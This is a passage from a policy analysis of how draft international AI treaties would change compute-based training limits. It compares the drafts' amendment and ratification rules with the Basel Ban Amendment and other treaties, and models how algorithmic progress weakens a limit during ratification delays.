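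The draft has no article on amendments, and Article III does not specify how a review would produce a new number. It does not specify what majority is needed, when a change would take effect, or whether a party that disagreed would be bound. Under Article X, the parties only "discuss possible changes" at yearly conferences. Article VI makes an international agency responsible for adjusting both numbers, but the agency does not exist yet, and the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it.

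Suppose that at the first review most parties want to cut the ceiling to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and a few refuse. The majority could argue that everyone had agreed in advance to an updated number, since Article II provides only that the ceiling "will start at" 10^24. The others could reply that the parties had agreed to review the number and had given the agency the power to change it. The second argument looks stronger, because only Article VI gives anyone that power. If that argument succeeded, the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention would apply, and the lower ceiling would bind only the parties that accepted it.

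Creating the agency would not by itself solve this. Its founding agreement would have to specify who votes on a new limit and whether a government could refuse it, and governments would probably have to ratify that agreement first.

The draft is much clearer about how the treaty would start and how a party could leave it. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification, so two countries could start it without waiting for the rest. A party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

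### Thirty days, then two governments

Scher and colleagues published their draft two years later, with a much fuller procedure for changing the ceiling. It also sets the initial ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would apply the rules. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee that body.

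Under Article III, the Director-General could change the limits alone and with immediate effect if "inaction poses a security risk". The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it by consensus. If the Director-General cut the ceiling from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 on 1 March, and the United States approved but China did not reply, the ceiling would return to 10^24 at the end of the month. Article III has no rule on whether the Director-General could then impose the same cut again.

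The emergency power seems designed for lowering a limit, since a delay in allowing larger training runs would probably not endanger anyone's security. The Director-General could also use it to change how large a chip cluster can be without being monitored and which research is banned, so one decision could adjust all the connected rules.

The draft is ambiguous about changes that are not urgent. Article IV lets the technical body "modify these thresholds" under the process in Article III, but in Article III the body only "proposes" changes to technical definitions. Each council member has a veto over the body's decisions. If the body decides and the members can only veto, a new threshold takes effect when both governments stay silent, but if the body only proposes, silence from either government blocks the change. The Basel Convention's two amendment routes differ in the same way.

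The rest of the draft supports the first reading. Under Article XIV, the technical body "may change specific definitions and implementation methods", subject to the council's veto. According to the commentary, such changes should be quick, with slower review afterwards. Negotiators could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that gives council members a fixed number of days to object.

Officials with power over definitions could also tighten or loosen a limit without changing the number, by changing how they count operations. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues convert operations to their 16-bit equivalent or count them all as they are, whichever gives the higher total. Both drafts use the figure 10^24, but they would treat some training runs differently.

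Article IV also lets the technical body authorise training runs above the ceiling for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, again subject to the council's veto. To judge whether the limits were still appropriate, the body could test models trained under the agreement and measure how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of computation.

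#### Amending the rest of the agreement

Changes to the agreement's purposes or governing bodies would require a formal amendment. The Executive Council would send the text to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment would take effect once the council reached consensus. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

Article XIV therefore involves no ratification and no exemption for a party that objects. This is very unusual. Only sixteen of the environmental procedures that Bélanger and Morin surveyed could bind an objecting party in this way. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but the clause requires only the council's support, which could mean two governments.

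They defend the small council as a way to keep the agreement flexible, and the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. They also point out that treaties that are hard to amend often go unamended. Governments have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, but have adapted the first through conferences every five years and supplemented the second with new treaties. The AI draft provides for a review conference every three years, open to all parties.

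#### Joining and leaving

The draft gives parties 120 days from its entry into force to move their larger chip clusters into monitored sites, but its final articles contain no clause on ratification or on how many states must consent before it takes effect. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a clause enters into force only when all the states that negotiated it have consented to be bound. Governments would surely write their own clause instead. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration for negotiators to revise, and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

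A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and other equipment that could help it build superhuman AI, under the council's supervision. If it later worked towards such a system, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware. Unlike the opponents of the Ban Amendment, a government without a seat on the council that disliked a new training limit under this draft would have to comply or leave on these terms.

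### The Council of Europe's rule

Governments began signing the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in September 2024. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, drew it up, and countries outside Europe can join. The convention sets broad duties to protect rights and manage risks, but it does not limit AI training.

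Its amendment clause, Article 28, is standard for Council of Europe treaties. Any party may propose an amendment, as may the conference of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member states. The Committee then decides whether to approve it. An approved amendment enters into force thirty days after all parties have told the Secretary General that they accept it.

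The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, but an amendment needs every party's acceptance, so a single party could hold one up indefinitely. This rule avoids a dispute like the one over Article 17(5), since there is no share to calculate, but each new party makes an amendment harder to bring into force. If governments added a training limit to the convention without changing this rule, each later change to the limit would need every party's consent, unless they also created a simpler procedure for such changes.

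The clauses compare as follows:

| Text and route | Initial limit | Who may change it | Vote | Ratification of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, yearly review | 10^24 FLOP | Not specified; the parties review it | None specified | Not specified; by default, a change binds only parties that accept it |
| Miotti, future agency | 10^24 FLOP | The agency, once the parties create it | Left to later negotiation | Left to later negotiation |
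| Scher and colleagues, urgent change | 10^24 FLOP | The Director-General, for thirty days | Council consensus to continue it | No |
| Scher and colleagues, ordinary change | 10^24 FLOP | The technical body | Either no veto or council consensus, depending on the reading | No |
| Scher and colleagues, formal amendment | Covers purposes and governing bodies | The Executive Council | Council consensus | No |
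| Council of Europe convention | None | The Committee of Ministers approves the text | Committee approval | Yes, acceptance by every party |

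## How could a ratification rule stall or distort a change to a training limit?

Under the most detailed draft of a training limit, the United States and China could change the limit for every other party. Many governments might refuse to join on those terms and insist on the usual rule, under which a change takes effect only after a set share of the parties has accepted it. The Ban Amendment took twenty-four years to enter into force, but the delay did not change which shipments its text prohibited. A training limit would weaken during such a delay, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

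### How much a limit weakens during a delay

The effect depends on the limit T, in FLOP, the factor g by which training methods improve each year, and the delay d, in years. A limit that stays at T for d years ends up allowing models that would have taken

T × g^d

If g is 3, the figure Scher and colleagues use, leaving the limit unchanged for a year has the same effect as tripling it. The table applies the formula to the delays of three real amendments, with two slower rates of improvement for comparison. Each entry is the factor by which the limit weakens.

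| Delay | g = 3 | g = 1.5 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years (Kigali) | 11 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 years (Doha) | 6,561 | 26 | 4.3 |
| 24 years (Basel) | 2.8 × 10^11 | 17,000 | 79 |

With threefold progress, even a delay as short as Kigali's would make a limit of 10^24 FLOP as permissive as a limit of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP was at the start. That exceeds the 10^25 FLOP ceiling that a less strict proposal would set from the beginning.

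The figure for twenty-four years is not a forecast, because progress would have to slow long before then. To cancel that much progress, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in four thousandths of a second. Nobody has good reason to think that a developer could ever train a modern language model that quickly. A training limit would also have stopped working much earlier. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks that limits on computation would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett is one of Scher's co-authors and shares the aim of halting development.

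The rate is uncertain even over a year or two. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. At a factor of 60, a limit would weaken tenfold in less than seven months, which is less time than the Basel parties' change on plastic waste took to come into effect through the opt-out procedure.

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small training runs as in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies this assumption as a weakness in current estimates of how much AI gains from better methods. If most improvements help mainly the largest runs, developers who must stay below 10^24 FLOP would gain less than the formula predicts.

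### What curbs on research could do

Governments could slow this weakening by restricting research into better methods. A limit on computation already restricts some of this research, because researchers have to run experiments, but probably not enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models, and estimates how much computation the original research took. About half would still have been possible if research had been capped at the computation used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nine needed almost no computation.

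The study covers only published successes, so it misses failed experiments. But researchers working under a cap would probably learn to use less computation, which would make the cap even less effective. For the innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount grew by a factor of about two and a half each year, so a cap might slow research more in future.

Under the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose, training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. If someone discovered a better method in secret, developers could not legally use it in such a run until the technical body approved it. For these runs, g could stay close to 1 even while research continued elsewhere, although small runs and illegal ones could still benefit from the new method.

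If research rules cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, an eight-year delay would weaken the limit about fourfold instead of 6,561-fold. The research rules would then matter more than the speed of ratification. But they would also need updating, and could stall in the same way if each change to the list or definition of banned research required ratification. Controls aimed at human researchers would also work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves (Barnett 2026).

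Delay can also undermine an agreement even if training methods don't improve, because countries keep building data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause development and watch each other for a secret restart. In its example, computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need twelve months to catch up, but after a two-year pause it would need less than six. The leading country then has less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries.

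Better terms could make the pause last longer. In Gan's example, it lasts 25.5 months if both sides make a verified commitment to safety research. An amendment adding that commitment would come too late if it took as long as the Kigali Amendment, a little over 26 months. Gan's numbers are illustrative and rest on assumed national interests, so the exact months mean little, but the example shows how even a fairly quick ratification could take too long.

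### Lowering the limit and raising it

The parties might also want to raise a limit, for example if researchers found reliable ways to make powerful models safe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in controls, predicts that countries will continually renegotiate their thresholds in both directions. They might lower the maximum size of clusters of uncontrolled chips if oversight worked badly and raise it if oversight worked well.

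If ratification stalls when the parties want to lower the limit, the limit becomes less effective. If it stalls when they want to raise it, a halt continues after most governments have decided it is no longer necessary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified when its restrictions should end because the treaty had achieved its purpose. Finke suggests that a training limit should last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. Deadlock would then tend to end the limit, whereas a ratification rule would preserve it. However, developers who knew the end date could spend the last years preparing to expand.

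Algorithmic progress partly makes up for a stalled increase. Suppose the parties vote to raise the limit tenfold, but too few governments ratify the change. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after about 25 months the old limit would allow models as capable as those the higher limit would have allowed at the time of the vote. The more that curbs on research slowed this progress, the less harm a stalled cut would do, but the more completely a stalled increase would prolong the halt.

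The default rule in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also makes raising a limit harder than lowering it. Countries that accept a lower limit can follow it without breaching the old one, but countries that accept a higher limit are still bound by the old one toward every party that has not accepted the change. If 39 of 40 parties agreed to raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in any of the 39 would still breach that country's duty to the fortieth. A waste exporter can apply different rules to different destinations, but a country can't apply different limits to the same training run.

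One country could therefore keep the old limit legally binding on everyone. The parties to the London Protocol worked around this problem for carbon dioxide exports with a resolution they all supported. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the problem with a rule that an increase binds every party once enough parties have accepted it.

### A cut from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP

A hypothetical treaty has 40 parties and a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. The parties vote to cut the limit to 10^23, and three-fourths of them must accept the cut before it enters into force. Four years later the treaty has 80 parties, and 45 of them have accepted the cut, including 30 of the original 40.

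| | At adoption | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 40 | 80 |
| Acceptances from original parties | 0 | 30 |
| Acceptances from all parties | 0 | 45 |
| Needed under the fixed-time approach | 30 of the original 40 | 30 of the original 40 (reached) |
| Needed under the current-time approach | 30 | 60 (15 short) |

Under the current-time approach, the cut does not enter into force, so the limit stays at 10^24 for every country. Under the fixed-time approach, the cut enters into force for the 45 countries that have accepted it, and the other 35 keep the old limit.

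The cut would also be out of date when it took effect. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be 81 times as efficient after four years. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would then allow models that would have taken 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP on the day of the vote, about eight times the old limit that the parties had thought too high. To be as strict after four years as the old limit was at the time of the vote, the new limit would have to be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Parties that expect a long ratification would therefore have to vote for a limit that suits the technology of several years later, which nobody can predict well.

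With two limits in force, training could move to the countries with the looser one. A developer barred from using 5 × 10^23 FLOP in one of the 45 countries that accepted the cut could rent a data centre in one of the other 35 and train the model there. It could then bring the model home, because the treaty restricts training but not use. Moving the model would be easy, since Barnett puts the leading openly released models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The 45 countries would lose business to the others and gain little safety.

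This prediction is an inference. Kellenberg and Levinson found no sign of similar detours in the waste trade, though their test was unreliable. But a developer can move a computation much more easily than a trader can a shipload of waste, if the other country has enough chips.

Accepting countries could forbid their companies to train abroad above the lower limit, or stop supplying chips to the 35. Stopping supply could be hard to justify under a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft, which denies powerful chips to countries outside the agreement but lets parties keep them, under supervision. A country that rejected an amendment would still be a party, so the others would have no clear ground for denying it chips.

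The wait could encourage the training that the parties wanted to prevent. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not apply to acts that took place before it entered into force, unless it provides otherwise. Developers could therefore rush to finish large runs before the lower limit applied. Barnett expects governments to be similarly tempted to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. Article 18 gives some protection, because a state that has accepted a treaty may not defeat its purpose before it enters into force. But this duty lasts only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and a state that has neither signed nor accepted the change has no such duty.

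### Counting countries or counting chips

Neither approach accounts for who holds the computing power. In the example, the 35 countries that have not accepted the cut might own nearly all the AI chips. The cut would then be in force but restrict hardly any large training runs. Or the United States, China and 20 other original parties might be the only ones to accept it. Most of the leading developers work in those two countries, but the cut would still be eight acceptances short of entering into force.

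The waste amendment had the same weakness, but the mismatch would probably be worse for AI because chip ownership and production are so concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

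TSMC is based in Taiwan, whose diplomatic position would complicate any count of states. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan's cooperation would be essential to enforcing a training limit, but Taiwan might not count towards the number of states needed to bring a new limit into force.

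### Remedies and their costs

Drafters could prevent or shorten a stall in several ways. The table shows how each would affect the cut to 10^23 FLOP in the example.

| Remedy | Effect on the cut | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed base | Needs 30 acceptances however many countries join | A newcomer's acceptance does not count, even if it has the largest data centres |
| Small fixed number, such as ten | In force once the ten keenest countries accept | The ten may own few chips, and they bear the cost before their rivals do |
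| Acceptance by named countries | In force only once the main owners of chips accept | Each named country has a veto, and the list can become outdated |
| Number placed in an opt-out annex | In force within about six months for all that do not object | Objectors keep the old limit |
| Technical body with temporary powers | In force at once, for a month | A few officials and governments decide for everyone |
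| Provisional application | Volunteers apply it at once | Volunteers can leave by giving notice |

A fixed base can't make the original parties ratify quickly, and the CITES amendment that took thirty years had one. Requiring only a small number of acceptances is much faster, as the Kigali Amendment showed, and the rule could also require acceptance by named countries. For example, a cut to the training limit might need ten acceptances, including those of the United States and China. There is a precedent in the UN Charter, which requires all permanent members of the Security Council to ratify an amendment before it takes effect.

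Instead of naming countries, drafters could require acceptance by parties that together hold a certain share of the world's AI chips. This rule would adjust as ownership changed, but someone would have to count the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would require each party to update a register of its larger clusters every 90 days. The register would help with the count, but it would miss chips that their owners had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

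An opt-out annex seems the best of the ordinary treaty procedures for lowering a limit. At threefold progress a year, a six-month wait weakens the limit by a factor of only 1.7. But the countries most likely to object are those with large AI industries, and governments may consider the limit too central to an AI treaty to change this way. Raising the limit through this procedure would be difficult unless the treaty overrode the default rule, under which the other countries would still owe the old limit to any country that objected.

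Temporary powers are the fastest remedy. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a limit weakens by only about 9% in thirty days, so the Director-General in Scher and colleagues' draft could use such powers before much had changed. The two governments on the Executive Council appoint the Director-General for a four-year term and can recall them, which gives those two governments, but no others, some protection against a reckless decision.

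Provisional application works better for lowering a training limit than for raising it, because no party could apply a higher limit early unless every party agreed.

According to UNEP, the Kigali Amendment commits countries to phasing down HFCs by more than 80% over thirty years, so a single ratification covers decades of reductions. An AI treaty could similarly provide that its limit falls by a factor of three each year unless the parties decide otherwise. The parties would have to guess the rate in advance. If progress was slower than expected, the limit would become too strict and they would have to raise it, which is harder than lowering it. Starting from 10^24, the limit would also fall to 10^22 in just over four years. Sites able to carry out a prohibited run would by then be much smaller and harder to detect.

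### The case for ratification

Several of these remedies are risky because they would bind governments to a limit they had not specifically accepted. A lower limit could stop training that a country's companies had spent billions preparing for. Finke argues that a country is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs. A government that had to follow a number it opposed might cheat secretly, which is more dangerous to the others than an open refusal to ratify, because they can plan for a refusal.

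Supporters of faster procedures can reply that governments consent to such a procedure when they join a treaty that contains it, and can leave if they regret it. Finke proposes a notice period of four months, which is about the shortest time in which developers have built a large AI data centre so far. Easy withdrawal would reassure governments about joining, but it would make the limit less reliable.

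Ratification also lets legislatures control what their countries promise. They would have to pass laws to enforce a training limit and pay for its consequences. In the United States, for example, Scher and colleagues note that the government might have to compensate companies if it seized their chips. They also acknowledge that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little or no benefit. A legislature could limit that risk by authorizing its government in advance to accept any limit within a set range, such as 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and requiring a new vote for anything outside it.

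The best argument for ratification is that it protects against raising a limit too soon, because a slow procedure gives legislatures and independent experts time to object. Developers would have a lot of money at stake, and Finke expects them to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limit, whether or not the danger had passed. A mistake could be permanent. Barnett argues that countries may have no way to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

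But a slow procedure protects only the number in the treaty. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two years of inaction in effect loosen the limit about ninefold without a vote. If the aim is to prevent hasty loosening, it makes more sense to use a fast procedure for cuts and require ratification only for increases.

Such a rule might make governments reluctant to agree to any cut, knowing how hard it would be to reverse. Drafters could reduce this reluctance by making each cut expire after, say, two years unless enough parties had ratified it by then. Governments could then respond quickly to new methods, and legislatures would still decide whether the lower limit lasted. However, a necessary cut could lapse just because legislatures were slow to ratify it.

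### Where the comparison with waste fails

With the Basel Ban Amendment and other treaties, meeting a high ratification threshold came to depend on countries with little interest in the matter, so negotiators should expect the same with a training limit. The waste case gives less support to the predictions that developers would move their training or rush to finish it, because the waste trade has no close parallel to either.

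An AI treaty might need far fewer participants than the Ban Amendment, which needed 66 acceptances. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most leading AI development. Two governments can act quickly when they want to. Finke recalls that the United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear weapons, for five years when it had only a month left. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. With so few parties, the main danger would be a quarrel between them, not the inattention that delayed the Ban Amendment.

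A government that limited its own AI developers while waiting for others would also take a greater risk than the EU did with waste exports. The EU kept its own export ban for almost twenty-two years while the amendment was pending, but a government that limited AI alone would expect to fall behind. In Gan's example, a leading country that stops while its rival continues loses a six-month lead in twelve months. The lead lasts that long because the rival can no longer copy new advances from the leader, but twelve months is far less time than the EU had.

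Late action can also achieve less for AI than it did for waste. When the Ban Amendment became law, it could still stop future shipments, and each one it stopped kept more toxic material out of the importing country. But a dangerous model needs to be trained only once. Barnett notes that training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few, so a lower training limit that entered into force after the model had spread would do little to contain it.
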